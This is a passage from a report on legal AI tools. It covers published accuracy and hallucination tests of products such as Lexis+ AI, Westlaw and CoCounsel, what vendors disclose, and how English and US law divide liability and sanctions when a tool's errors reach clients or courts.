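Shared testing could still replace much of the in-house expertise that a small firm lacks. An association or a consultant could check whether a product can read scans, omits the ends of long files, is fooled by misleading documents or gets worse after an update. The results would be much the same for every customer, so 500 firms would waste money by paying for the tests separately. The association would have to keep its test documents secret, or vendors would tune their products to pass.

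No outsider can test the tool on a firm's own contracts and playbook without seeing them, and client confidentiality may rule that out. A consultant could design the sample, explain the 3/*n* rule and provide a spreadsheet, but the firm's own lawyers would have to read the contracts. For a five-lawyer firm, the most realistic arrangement is to choose from products that someone independent has tested, try the most promising one on 30 contracts the firm knows to be bad, and then read a random sample of the contracts the tool clears. The firm would do well to budget for the hours that last step takes before it signs, because they may cost more than the subscription.

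## What vendors disclose and what outsiders have tested

A firm can test one or two tools on its own documents, but few can compare every product on the market. To do so, they depend on vendors' figures and outside tests. Both are scarce, and the best-known outside test is more than two years old.

### The Stanford test

Magesh and colleagues collected several claims that vendors made in 2023 and 2024 about legal research tools, which answer questions of law by searching a database of cases and statutes. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". Casetext, which created CoCounsel, wrote that its product "does not make up facts". Thomson Reuters, which bought Casetext, said it avoided hallucinations by relying on trusted content in Westlaw, its legal database. All three companies reasoned that a model is unlikely to invent anything when it works from real legal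 documents.

The researchers wanted to test tools from both LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, the two companies that dominate US legal research. Thomson Reuters turned down three requests for access to its main tool, Westlaw AI-Assisted Research, so the team tested Ask Practical Law AI, a Thomson Reuters product that searches only the company's practice guides, checklists and articles. In the first version of the study, published in May 2024, it answered 18% of the questions accurately, compared with 65% for Lexis+ AI.

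Critics called the comparison unfair. LawSites (2024) reports that Greg Lambert of the law firm Jackson Walker tried one of the study's examples in the Westlaw tool, asking why Justice Ginsburg dissented in *Obergefell*, the Supreme Court's same-sex marriage case. She had joined the majority. Ask Practical Law AI had accepted the false premise, but the Westlaw tool corrected it. Emily Colbert of Thomson Reuters wrote that her team had designed the Practical Law product to decline questions outside its own content, and that the company had provided the Westlaw tool after seeing the study a few days before publication. Daniel Ho, a Stanford law professor and co-author, answered that the three earlier refusals showed how badly the field lacked transparency. The two accounts are compatible, since Thomson Reuters gave access only once it knew a study was about to appear.

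The researchers then tested the Westlaw tool as well, and it did worse than Lexis+ AI. They used 202 questions, which they had registered publicly in advance so that nobody could accuse them of keeping only the ones that tripped the tools up:

- 80 were general research questions, including some from bar exam courses.
- 70 concerned law that varies between places or had recently changed.
- 30 asked for simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion.
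- 22 contained a false premise, like the one about Justice Ginsburg.

LexisNexis's terms of service prohibited automated access, so the team pasted in each question by hand. People with legal expertise graded every answer. A fourth evaluator, who had not seen the first grades, regraded 48 answers and agreed on 85% of them.

An answer counted as accurate if it was correct and its citations supported it. It counted as incomplete if the tool declined to answer, or answered correctly without citing support. It counted as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support the claim it was cited for.

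| Product | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% |

Ask Practical Law AI seldom gave a full answer, which made its overall hallucination rate look as good as that of Lexis+ AI. Excluding incomplete answers, about 45% of the answers from each Thomson Reuters product were hallucinated, compared with 21% from Lexis+ AI. A buyer who is given only a hallucination rate should therefore ask how many questions the tool declined. All three products hallucinated less than GPT-4 did without a legal database, so retrieval did help.

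LexisNexis's promise could be true and still mislead a customer. When the researchers asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, it named a real case, with a real citation, that another judge had decided. Jeffrey Pfeifer, LexisNexis's chief product officer, told LawSites that the promise covered linked citations, which a user can open and read. When the company released a new version that spring, it wrote that "our promise is not perfection" but that all linked citations were free of hallucination.

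The products also failed for different reasons. Poor search results contributed to 47% of Lexis+ AI's hallucinations and 20% of Westlaw's. Faulty reasoning, often about documents that seemed relevant, contributed to 61% of Westlaw's hallucinations. Westlaw's answers were also the longest, averaging 350 words against 219 for Lexis+ AI, which created more opportunities for error.

Mike Dahn, who runs Westlaw's products at Thomson Reuters, replied that the tool was about 90% accurate in the company's own tests. Those tests used hundreds of real research questions; two lawyers graded each answer, and a more senior one settled disagreements. Dahn suggested that the Stanford team had included kinds of question that customers rarely or never ask.

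The difficulty of the questions probably explains part of the gap, because the researchers deliberately chose hard ones and did not present their rates as typical of everyday use. But even if every incomplete answer had counted as right, the Westlaw tool would have scored only 67%. The company's reply did not include its questions or the answers, so readers cannot tell how much of the remaining gap comes from easier questions and how much from more generous marking.

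### What newer tests found

The Stanford figures of 17% and 33% are out of date and can't be taken as error rates for tools on sale today. LexisNexis upgraded its product within weeks of the first tests, and LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) points out that the study covers neither LexisNexis's Protégé nor the CoCounsel product that Westlaw's owner released in August 2025. The study also tested legal research, and Magesh and colleagues note that a test of summaries would need a different definition of hallucination, because a summary has to be faithful to the client's document rather than to the law in general.

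In *Benchmarking Legal RAG*, another Stanford group (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) tested the same two companies' newer features for surveying the law of all 50 states at once. They asked 1,647 yes-or-no questions about unemployment insurance, such as whether a given state lets people keep their benefits while they start a business. Lawyers at the US Department of Labor, who spend more than six months a year compiling this information, supplied the answer key.

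| Tool | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Westlaw AI | 58% | 50% | 91% |
| Lexis+ AI | 64% | 69% | 29% |
| STARA, before correction | 83% | 76% | 87% |
| STARA, after correction | 92% | 94% | 89% |

The two commercial tools have similar accuracy but make opposite errors. Westlaw AI found nearly all the laws, but half of its yes answers were wrong. A lawyer could use its results as a first list and check each entry. Lexis+ AI gave fewer wrong yes answers but missed seven in ten of the laws, and a lawyer who read only its list would not find them.

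STARA is a research tool that some of the same researchers helped to build. When they checked its apparent errors, they found that many were relevant laws the Labor Department's own lawyers had overlooked, and they corrected STARA's score. They did not do this for the commercial tools, which had far more apparent errors to check, so some of the 596 results counted as false alarms for Westlaw AI may also have been correct. The same correction would probably help Lexis+ AI less, because its main fault was missing laws that the department had listed. Westlaw also accepted only 300 characters per question, so the researchers had to cut most of the background, but its customers face the same limit.

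Vals AI's *VLAIR*, published in October 2025, reported much better results on everyday research. It put 200 questions from law firms to four products and to a group of US lawyers who could use any resource except generative AI. Lawyers and law librarians marked the answers without knowing who had written them. Half of the score was for accuracy, 40% for the quality of the sources and 10% for presentation. The products scored between 74% and 78% overall, and the lawyers scored 69%.

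Three of the four products tested, Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage, were built for lawyers. The fourth, ChatGPT, matched them on accuracy at 80%, but the legal products scored higher on sources, 76% to 70%. A firm that pays for a specialist research tool may therefore be paying mostly for better citations, though these are very useful to someone who has to check them.

Vals AI had a customer relationship with at least one of the companies it tested. It thinks the lawyers lost marks because their answers were shorter than the model answers required. Its results fit the Stanford group's on questions about more than one jurisdiction. Scores on these were 14 points lower on average, and everyone struggled with the only 50-state question. But the report has no scores for Westlaw, CoCounsel or Lexis+ AI, so it can't show whether the products in the first Stanford test have improved.

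### Who stays out

Vals AI tests a product only with the vendor's approval and lets the vendor withdraw before publication. Legaltech Hub's *Vals AI Releases Benchmarking Report Assessing Capabilities of Top Legal GenAI Platforms* says that vendors in the February 2025 study, which covered summarisation, could withdraw from a single task or from everything. Law360's *Harvey Leads In Benchmarking Study Against Human Lawyers* reports that LexisNexis withdrew from every task except legal research. Vals AI postponed that task to a separate study, and the vendors that had signed up for the task then chose not to join. As a result, neither study's report contains a score for Lexis+ AI.

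Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis told LawSites that they had not opted in to the October study, and gave no reason. vLex, which makes Vincent AI, agreed to take part but withdrew before publication. It said the benchmark was not designed for enterprise AI tools. Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* reports that at least one big vendor took part and then did not want its results shown.

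Artificial Lawyer suggests several reasons why vendors might stay out of the study. Vendors have complained that products changed too much between testing and publication in earlier studies. Vals AI collected the answers for this one in July and published in mid-October, a delay that Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out* also expected vendors to object to. A vendor may also feel that the tasks suit a rival's product better. A market leader has more to lose than a start-up, since losing by even one point would make an unwelcome headline.

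The complaint about the age of the results is reasonable, but the small vendors accepted the same delay. An old result is also more useful to buyers than one the vendor has withdrawn, provided it carries a date so that they can allow for its age.

Withdrawals by weaker products also raise the published average above the average for the whole market. Suppose six products would score 50%, 60%, 65%, 75%, 80% and 85%, and lawyers score 69%. The average product is about as good as the lawyers. If the three weakest withdraw, the published average is 80%, every product in the report beats the lawyers, and readers may conclude that legal AI in general beats them too.

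Vendors publicise outside tests that suit them. Pfeifer disputed the hallucination rate that the Stanford team found, yet LexisNexis promoted the study's first version under a headline saying it gave accurate answers at over three times the rate of a Thomson Reuters product, the narrower Ask Practical Law AI.

Thomson Reuters advertises that CoCounsel beat the lawyers by more than ten points on each of its four tasks in the February Vals study. In Vals AI's own scores, CoCounsel led by about two points on data extraction and trailed by about two on chronologies. Its average lead across the four tasks was nearly 12 points, so Thomson Reuters seems to have taken a claim that is true of the average and applied it to each task. Buyers can check the original report in a few minutes.

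### What vendors measure themselves

Thomson Reuters has since built its own benchmark, CoCoBench. *When Legal AI Is Evaluated Like Legal Work, the Results Change* (Alexander, 2026) describes a trial on 50 assignments that would each take a lawyer six hours on average. In one, written by a former litigation partner at Kirkland & Ellis, a client has received an antitrust complaint and wants a memo on the claims and possible defences. CoCounsel finished every assignment in under eight minutes, and experienced lawyers preferred its work to the expert's reference answer on nearly 40% of them.

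These tasks are long and realistic, and the result is impressive if the reviewers judged fairly. It shows that CoCounsel can produce work that lawyers sometimes prefer to an expert's. On the other 60% or so of tasks, the reviewers thought CoCounsel's answer was no better than the expert's, and the announcement does not separate near misses from serious failures. It also omits competitors' scores and the error rate, which is what a firm most needs when deciding how carefully to check a CoCounsel memo.

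Thomson Reuters evidently collects much of this information. Alexander writes that CoCoBench separates properly supported claims from those with no citation, faulty reasoning, an invented authority or the wrong source. Like Magesh and colleagues, he considers a real case cited for the wrong point more dangerous than an invented one. In a 2024 podcast interview, Dahn had mostly described hallucinations as made-up cases and statutes. The company now measures the right kinds of error, but has published only the favourable headline result.

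Microsoft's figures are less informative. Ambrogi reports the share of suggested edits that users kept, and also that the company's internal evaluations of its contract tool found more than 90% fluency, 95% conciseness and 85% relevance. A fluent, concise and relevant edit can still set the wrong liability cap. Neither these scores nor the share of edits kept accounts for clauses the tool missed.

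A buyer can't rank CoCounsel against Copilot from these figures, because each company chose its own tasks and measures. But a firm could use them as a starting point for questions to the vendors. It could ask Thomson Reuters how many of the 50 memos contained an invented or wrongly cited authority, and ask Microsoft how many problem clauses its tool missed in a set of contracts that lawyers had already marked up.

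### Why the underlying model matters

Harvey's founders started from the idea that "the models are the product", according to the Harvard Law School Center on the Legal Profession. Vendors now add much more around the model, but their products still have many of the model's tendencies, including guessing.

Accuracy scores can hide large differences in how often leading models guess when they do not know a fact. On LegalBench, a collection of legal reasoning tasks, the three best models in October 2026 scored 88.6%, 88.5% and 88.3%, according to Vals AI's *LegalBench Leaderboard and Methodology*, so a buyer comparing them by accuracy would see almost no difference. But when Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, measured guessing in autumn 2026, it found that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at its highest setting guessed on 59% of the questions it could not answer correctly, while Google's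 Gemini 4 Argon guessed on 4%.

Suppose two models each know the answers to 70 of 100 questions. On the other 30, the model that guesses at the higher rate gives about 18 wrong answers, and the one that guesses at the lower rate gives about one and declines to answer the rest. The test questions were on general knowledge, and a legal product that supplies the right documents will leave its model less to guess about. The difference in guessing rates matters most when the search fails and the model has to recognise that the answer is missing.

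In *Commit or Abstain?*, Demir (2026) tested whether language models decline to answer case-law questions when none of the offered answers is right. Each of 5,314 questions showed a passage from a US court opinion with the explanation of one citation blanked out, and asked which of five holdings (the points a court decided) belonged there. Demir added a sixth option, "none of these", to every question, and in 1,670 of them replaced the right holding with a similar one from another case. Six general language models, mostly small and cheap, still picked a holding in 38% to 86% of those 1,670 questions. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the lowest rate and GPT-4o-mini, an old OpenAI model, had the highest.

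Small models matter because a single request to a product such as Harvey's can involve hundreds of model calls. The vendor therefore has good reason to use a cheap model for routine calls, which may well include checking citations. Demir ran the models with little or no reasoning, so a vendor that pays for more reasoning might get better results.

Demir also tried "decision models", which give a probability for each option and write no text. The most cautious, Jev, picked a wrong holding in 30% of the cases with no right answer. But it also declined to answer 26% of the questions that did have one, while every general model declined fewer than 8%. When Demir accepted the best general model's answer only if a decision model agreed, wrong citations fell by half, but more questions had to go to a person. A law firm would usually accept that, since an unnecessary lookup takes minutes and a wrong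 citation can end up in court.

A vendor's choice of model, and of a second model to check the first, can change how often a product cites the wrong authority. Customers often learn little about either choice. In 2024, Magesh and colleagues could say only that Westlaw's tool appeared to run on GPT-4. LexisNexis had disclosed that every request went through at least five "checkpoints", but gave little technical detail. Some vendors, such as Legora, name their model provider, but one provider may sell a dozen models that behave quite differently.

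### When the model changes or disappears

The Stanford team noticed Lexis+ AI's answers changing during the study. They could not tell whether LexisNexis had changed its own software or the provider had changed the model. A law firm would have the same difficulty, and might not notice the change unless it kept running the same test documents.

A newer model can also be worse at a particular task. Demir cites a study of eight generations of ChatGPT models, in which GPT-5.1 invented citations more often than the best version of GPT-4o from mid-2024.

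Sometimes a provider is forced to change the models it offers. On 12 June 2026, according to the legal publication Lawfare, the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. They became available again on 1 July. Any vendor whose product relied on one of them would have had to switch to another model or suspend the affected features for nearly three weeks. If the switch happened automatically, a firm partway through reviewing 1,000 contracts could have had half of them screened by one model and half by another, with different mistakes in each half.

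A vendor that supports several providers can keep its product running in such a case. That helps customers only if the vendor has tested the substitute model on the same work and tells them when it switches. The simplest protection is for the product to record which model and version handled each document. If a model later turns out to miss a certain clause, the firm can find the contracts it needs to recheck.

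### Disclosure and the case for secrecy

Vendors have some good arguments for secrecy. Pfeifer attributed the quality of LexisNexis's answers to its own methods for interpreting questions, ranking sources and checking citations. Publishing those methods in detail would presumably help competitors copy them. Testers also have to keep their questions secret. Vals AI did not show its questions to vendors, and the Stanford team withheld half of its own.

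Neither argument justifies hiding error rates, because they don't help a competitor copy the product. Thomson Reuters instead objects that outsiders may use a product for the wrong purpose or define errors unfairly. In 2024 it asked for benchmarks and definitions developed with the industry, and Dahn proposed a consortium that would include the Stanford researchers.

Magesh and colleagues are wary of vendor-led tests. They point to facial recognition and hiring software, where such audits missed serious problems with accuracy and fairness. They would prefer something like the US government's testing programme for facial recognition, in which a public body compares the products. Vendors could still advise on which tasks are realistic, as long as they could not withdraw a bad score.

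Without such a body, each firm has to evaluate tools itself, which is hard for rich firms and harder still for small ones. Paul Weiss, one of the largest US firms, tested Harvey for nearly a year and a half without developing "hard metrics", according to Stanford HAI's *AI on Trial* (2024), because checking the output took so much work that the firm could not easily measure the time saved.

Voluntary disclosure schemes, such as the transparency charter of Litig, a British legal technology group, are a cheaper alternative. A charter can make vendors' statements easier to compare, though it cannot stop a vendor from choosing tests that favour its product. The most useful disclosures would be the name and version of each model, advance notice of changes, the vendor's definition of an error, and the number of test questions the product got wrong or declined to answer.

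Vendors may resist naming the model because a customer who learns that a product runs on an OpenAI model may wonder whether ChatGPT would be good enough, especially after seeing the two score the same on accuracy. Disclosing the other items should take a large vendor little effort. Thomson Reuters already runs automated checks on every CoCoBench test and sorts the citation errors by type, so it could publish the totals with each new version.

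## Who answers when a bought tool is wrong

A London law firm acts for a client buying a company with 1,000 customer contracts. The client wants to know which contracts let the customer leave if the company changes owners. The firm's screening tool wrongly clears one of these contracts, no lawyer reads it, and the purchase goes ahead. The customer then leaves, which costs the client £400,000.

The fault may lie in the vendor's search, which skipped a schedule, or in the model. But the client's only contract is with the firm, so the client would normally claim against the firm first.

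### The client's claim against the firm

Under English law, a firm is liable for a missed clause only if the client proves that the firm failed to use reasonable care and skill, and that this failure caused the loss.

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's July 2026 statement is the best guide to how a court would judge the firm's use of the tool. It is not law, but the taskforce points out that English judges have adopted its earlier statements on cryptoassets and smart contracts, according to Legal Futures' *Lawyers “could be negligent” for failing to use AI*. A detailed summary, A&O Shearman's *AI liability*, comes from a law firm that also helps to sell AI agents. It gives several examples of conduct that could put a professional in breach:

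- using a system without investigating it first, especially a new one or one from an untested provider
- using it for clients without understanding it well enough
- not telling the client where AI did the work
- putting confidential information into a system that does not protect it
- not overseeing the output

The lawyers at the firm in the example checked every contract the tool flagged but read none of those it cleared. The client could argue that a careful firm would have read a random sample of the cleared contracts, but would have trouble proving causation. A sample of 100 from the 940 cleared contracts had only about one chance in nine of including the contract in dispute. Even if the tool missed five contracts, the sample would more likely than not have contained none of them, so the firm can argue that sampling would probably have changed nothing.

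The client's better argument is that competent lawyers read the contracts with the biggest customers themselves, whatever the tool reports. A court would hear expert evidence on whether they do. Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026), which is about doctors, quotes the taskforce's view that reasonable care is "profession-specific, task-specific, and situation-specific". Firms have no settled way of using these tools yet, so honest experts could easily disagree. A firm has a good defence if a respectable body of lawyers would have done the same, though a court can reject a common practice that makes no sense.

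Even if the client proves negligence, it will probably not recover the full £400,000. *Allied Maples v Simmons & Simmons*, a 1995 case that also concerned solicitors' advice on an acquisition, shows how English courts value such a loss. The client has to prove what it would have done with the right advice. Where the result also depended on somebody else, the court values the chance that the client lost. If this client would have asked the seller to take £300,000 off the price, and there was a 60% chance of the seller agreeing, the claim is worth £180,000.

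### The firm's claim against the vendor, and the vendor's against the provider

The firm now owes £180,000 and tries to recover the money from the vendor, which it pays £50,000 a year. It first has to find a promise that the vendor broke. If the vendor never promised in the contract that the tool would find every clause, a tool that finds 45 out of 50 may be working as sold.

Standard terms for business software make it harder for a firm to recover its losses from the supplier. They commonly provide the service "as is", make the customer responsible for checking results, exclude indirect losses, and cap the supplier's liability at the fees paid over the previous 12 months. Under such a cap, a firm that paid £50,000 in that period can recover no more than that. AI companies often add an indemnity, a promise to cover certain claims, but it usually concerns copyright in the output and does not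 help a firm whose summary was wrong. English courts can strike down an unreasonable exclusion in a supplier's standard terms, but they are reluctant to do so when both parties are businesses.

A claim in negligence is another option. The taskforce gives the example of a tool that helps radiologists read scans. Its developer may owe the patient a duty of care if it knew, or should have known, that the tool probably made harmful errors that radiologists would struggle to spot. A missed clause is also hard to spot, and the vendor of a contract tool knows what lawyers use it for. But the client loses only money, and English law is much slower to impose a duty to protect strangers from purely financial loss than from physical injury.

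If the client could not have sued the vendor, the firm cannot use the Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978 to recover a share of the damages from it, because the Act applies only between wrongdoers who are both liable to the victim for the same damage. The firm also cannot rely on product liability law. As A&O Shearman explain, the UK's strict liability rules apply to AI only inside a physical product that causes death, injury or damage to private property. The European Union's revised rules, which take effect on 9 December 2026, cover software, but they protect people and their property and do not compensate a company for losing a customer.

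The vendor's position against the model provider is even weaker, given the taskforce's doubts about holding foundation model developers liable for unforeseeable uses. A&O Shearman describe application developers as the "squeezed middle", because a vendor that accepts liability to law firms may be unable to pass it on to its own supplier. When the provider sells the legal product itself, as Anthropic and OpenAI now do, the firm at least has a contract with the company that trained the model, though it may well contain the same kind of liability cap.

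The table shows who bears the £400,000 in the example. It assumes a 12-month cap and no successful claim against the provider.

| | Firm negligent, vendor in breach | Firm negligent, vendor not in breach | Firm not negligent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client | £220,000 | £220,000 | £400,000 |
| Firm and its insurer | £130,000 | £180,000 | £0 |
| Vendor | £50,000 | £0 | £0 |
| Model provider | £0 | £0 | £0 |

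The last column is the oddest because a serious fault in the tool could cost the vendor nothing, provided its customers were careful. A firm that took proper care owes the client nothing and so has no damages to pass on to the vendor. The client has no contract with the vendor and would struggle to sue it in negligence.

The taskforce also discusses duties that an organisation cannot escape by delegating the work. A hospital trust could be liable for a faulty diagnostic tool even if it had taken every reasonable step, and would then have to seek a contribution from the developer. A&O Shearman give hospitals and employers as examples. A court would have to extend the idea a long way to cover a law firm advising a company on a purchase.

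### What professional rules require

A regulator can discipline a lawyer even if no client has lost money. In the United States, each state has its own conduct rules, mostly based on the American Bar Association's Model Rules. The association's Formal Opinion 512, published in July 2024, explains how the Model Rules apply to generative AI. It does not bind the states, but many lawyers follow it. In England and Wales, the main texts are the Solicitors Regulation Authority's code and the High Court's judgment in Ayinde.

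| Duty | United States | England and Wales |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | Rule 1.1: a reasonable understanding of what the particular tool can and cannot do | Rule 3.2: a competent service. Ayinde: check AI research against authoritative sources before using it |
| Confidentiality | Rule 1.6: the client's informed consent before its information goes into a tool that learns from what users enter | Rule 6.3: keep clients' affairs confidential unless the client consents or the law allows disclosure |
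| Supervision | Rules 5.1 and 5.3: managers set policies and train staff, and take reasonable care over outside suppliers | Rule 3.5: a solicitor stays accountable for work that others do on the solicitor's behalf |

Neither system requires lawyers to understand how a model works internally. Under Opinion 512, a lawyer can learn a tool's limits personally or rely on someone who knows them, and has to keep up as the tool changes. The standard for English lawyers seems similar. Deka Chambers' *You could be liable for not using AI* (2026) reports the taskforce's view that a lawyer should be able to explain how the intended tool works to the client's advantage. To do that, a lawyer would need some idea of how often the tool misses things, but wouldn't need to know what a token is.

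Under Opinion 512, how much checking is enough depends on the tool and the task. For example, a lawyer who uses AI to summarise a large number of long contracts may not have to read every contract if the tool's summaries were accurate in an earlier test that compared them by hand with a smaller set of documents.

This rule sensibly doesn't require exhaustive checking, but it sets no size for the smaller set. Under the 3/*n* rule, 100 contracts without an error are consistent with an error rate of up to 3%, which may be acceptable for a routine clean-up of old agreements but far too high for an acquisition. A lawyer could follow the example and still know very little about the tool's rare mistakes.

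The duty in the High Court's *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (2025) is stricter but narrower. The court held that anyone who uses AI for legal research must check it against authoritative sources, such as the official law reports, before advising a client or addressing a court. The same duty applies to lawyers who rely on somebody else's AI research, just as it would if they relied on a trainee's work or an internet search. The judges were concerned with fake citations, which have an obvious source to check against. They did not consider summaries of a client's own documents. The authoritative source for such a summary is the full set of documents, and a lawyer who had to read them all would have no reason to buy the tool.

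In Ayinde, the court also wanted the people who run law firms and barristers' chambers to take "practical and effective measures" to make sure that every lawyer understands these duties. It warned that in later cases it would ask whether they had done this, and a policy that nobody follows is unlikely to be enough.

In England, the Upper Tribunal's immigration chamber warned in *Munir* in 2026 that failures to supervise AI use would probably lead to referrals to the solicitors' regulator, according to Slaughter and May's *First court case win for AI-powered law firm*. In the US, some courts have written their own rules. The US District Court for the District of Kansas' *Standing Order 26-01* (2026) allows the court to require a party to swear which AI tool it used and which parts of a filing came from it.

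The EU AI Act adds little for most firms that buy these tools. Under the Act, an organisation that uses AI in its work is a deployer, and Article 4 requires deployers to give their staff enough training to use it properly. Deployers of high-risk systems must also follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it and keep its logs for at least six months. The high-risk list includes systems that help judges to research the law or apply it to facts, but not a law firm's contract review tools. A firm that used AI to screen job applicants would be deploying a high-risk system.

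In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amendments that would delay the high-risk duties from August 2026 to as late as December 2027. They would also replace the training duty with a duty on governments and the Commission to encourage training. Contract review stays off the high-risk list whether or not the amendments pass, and a firm that trains its lawyers to meet their professional duties would have little to change in either case.

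### Client data and privilege

Client documents pass through two or three companies before a summary comes back. If the tool learns from what users enter, general wording in an engagement letter is not enough for informed consent under Opinion 512, because the client has to understand the risk. Most business products do not train on customers' data, so the firm's main task is to confirm this for every company that handles the documents. A vendor's promise not to train on the data gives little protection if its contract with the model provider lacks the same promise.

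In 2026, American courts began setting similar conditions for documents that one side in a lawsuit hands to the other. Justin Smith reports in *Morgan v. V2X Decision Marks Signals a Turning Point* (2026) that the court barred the parties from uploading confidential material to an AI tool unless its provider had agreed by contract not to train on it. The court also required a right to have the material deleted. In *Jeffries v. Harcros Chemicals Results in Case-Specific Ban on Open-Loop AI Tools* (2026), Smith describes a second ruling, which barred "open-loop" tools for everything disclosed in that case but allowed secure, closed ones. He writes for Everlaw, which sells software of the permitted kind.

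Giving an AI tool access to documents can break a court order that requires safeguards before they are submitted to such tools, even if nobody uploads anything. In *Airbnb v. Tillman*, a man defending himself in a trademark case gave OpenAI's Codex access to a folder of Airbnb's confidential files. He argued that the files had never left his own drive, but admitted that the program had reviewed an expert's report. On 2 December 2026, a magistrate judge in Kansas held that he had submitted the files to the tool without first certifying the safeguards the order required (Robinson, 2026, *Kansas court says an AI agent's folder access was submission*). A law firm that connects an assistant to its whole document store could make the same mistake in hundreds of cases at once.

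Clients also worry about privilege, the rule that lets them keep communications with their lawyer from an opponent. American law separately protects "work product", meaning documents prepared for a lawsuit. On the same day in February 2026, two federal judges reached opposite results on whether people lose these protections by using a chatbot.

In *United States v. Heppner*, a criminal defendant used a publicly available AI tool to set out his possible defences and later gave the documents to his lawyers. The court held that prosecutors could read them. Perkins Coie's *Heppner and Gilbarco* gives the reasons: the tool was not a lawyer, its owner trained it on users' entries, and its privacy policy allowed the owner to share information with others, including the government. The documents were also not work product, because no lawyer had asked for them.

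In *Warner v. Gilbarco*, the judge protected material that a person without a lawyer had prepared with ChatGPT. The judge reasoned that AI programs "are tools, not persons", so using one did not amount to showing the material to somebody else. Paul, Weiss' *Federal courts reach different outcomes on whether AI-generated materials warrant work product* identifies this as the main difference between the federal courts' rulings on AI-generated materials.

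Neither case involved a lawyer using a product bought on business terms. As National Law Review points out, *Heppner* depended on the consumer privacy terms and the lack of direction from a lawyer, and a law firm's use would normally differ on both. So the greater risk probably comes from clients. A finance director who pastes the firm's advice into a free chatbot to shorten it may give up a protection that the firm has paid a vendor to preserve. Firms should warn clients about this at the start of a case.

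Confidentiality also conflicts with the need for records. Many firms ask for zero data retention, under which the provider does not store requests or answers. That reduces the damage from a leak, but may leave nobody able to show what the tool did if something goes wrong. In a memo on 3 December 2026, the US attorney general told federal prosecutors to consider whether a company's records allow a reliable account of its use of AI. Robinson (2026), in *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI did*, reports that the memo names zero retention as an example. The memo creates no new duty to keep records.

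English courts may take a similar approach in civil claims. The taskforce thinks a judge could draw conclusions against a defendant whose failure to keep records made it impossible to tell what had caused the harm. The firm's best option is to store its own copy of each request and answer, with the model's name and version, and have the provider keep nothing. Goodman notes that the judge in the Pinsent Masons case could read the transcript of the associate's exchange with the AI tool, which is unusual. Without the transcript, nobody outside the firm could have known that the tool's output included an instruction to check.

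### How courts divide the blame

The Kansas patent case gives the clearest breakdown of who is responsible. The judge imposed sanctions under Rule 11 of the federal civil procedure rules, which treats a lawyer's signature as confirmation that the signer has personally made reasonable inquiries, a duty the signer cannot leave to a colleague. In US District Court for the District of Kansas' *Lexos Media IP, LLC v. Overstock.com, Inc* (2026), the judge found that all five lawyers had broken the rule by signing, then set each penalty according to the lawyer's part in the failure. Law360's *4 Attys Sanctioned Over AI Hallucinations In Legal Brief* and The Law Reporters' *AI-generated ‘Hallucinations’ in Patent Case* report the fines.

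| Lawyer | Part in the two filings | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Main drafter, from a separate small firm | Used ChatGPT and did not check the citations | $5,000 and a report to disciplinary authorities |
| Lead lawyer | Never looked at either document | $3,000 and a certificate describing the firm's procedures |
| Colleague of the lead lawyer | Worked on a different filing due at the same time | $3,000 |
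| Local counsel | Read both drafts on the day they were due, but checked no citations | $1,000 |
| Second colleague | Drafted some early sections of one document | None |

The third lawyer's fine is a useful warning. He had been busy with another document and signed these two without reading them. For that, he was fined three times as much as the local counsel, who had at least read them.

Local counsel are lawyers admitted in the court's own state who file documents for an out-of-state team. They often receive a finished draft hours before the deadline. In the Delaware federal case mentioned earlier, Law360 reports that the judge fined two lawyers $3,000 each but did not fine the local counsel, who had accepted responsibility for the brief's errors. The Kansas local counsel was also short of time, but had to pay. Courts differ on whether to fine local counsel in this position, so to be safe,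 a local lawyer should refuse to sign without time to check the citations.

In the Pinsent Masons case, the English judge placed more of the blame on supervisors. He named the solicitor and the partner who had failed to supervise the work, but not the junior lawyer, who seemed to have "almost entirely outsourced the thinking process" to the tool. He intended the ruling as a public admonishment of the two supervisors and the firm, the Law Gazette reports. In Ayinde, the High Court had thought admonishment alone would rarely be enough. Pinsent Masons has also referred itself to the regulator, so a further penalty remains possible.

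In the High Court's *Anthony Malcolm Cork & Anor v Mark Smith* (2026), the judge stressed that the client had done nothing wrong. The client wanted only a routine order moving insolvency cases from one practitioner to another, which judges almost always make without a hearing. The client had to hire new solicitors and got the order more than seven weeks after applying.

A lawyer's fake citations can delay a client's case or end it. NWSidebar's *Parade of Horribles* (2026) reports that a federal judge in Oregon struck out briefs containing fake citations and permanently dismissed the plaintiffs' claims. The judge gave heavy weight to evidence that one of the plaintiffs had helped to produce the false material with an AI tool. An innocent client who lost a claim that way would have a strong negligence case against the lawyers.

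These few decisions follow no settled formula. Courts look at who signed, who used the tool, who should have been supervising and who admitted the error. The firm's size and the quality of its written policy seem to matter less, although a good policy helped the firm avoid a penalty in the Delaware Chancery case. The fines in the Kansas case came to $12,000, which is small for a patent dispute, and the publicity probably did more harm. Courts can sanction lawyers and parties but not a company that merely sold one of them a tool, so these rulings put no pressure on vendors.

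### Errors that stay private, and who insures them

All these cases began with a document submitted to a court. A bad summary or a wrongly cleared contract usually stays between the firm and the client. If it causes a loss, the firm's insurer often settles the claim on confidential terms, so the vendor's other customers and people studying these tools don't hear of it.

A lack of published claims is weak evidence that the tools are safe. Burges Salmon's *Who is liable if AI goes wrong* says few AI liability cases have reached the courts so far. Gatehouse Chambers' *The ghost in the machine* predicts an "inevitable rise" in negligence claims after the Pinsent Masons case. Barristers who handle such claims have an interest in that forecast, but the reasoning is fair, since contracts that a tool cleared in 2025 may not cause a dispute until 2028 or later.

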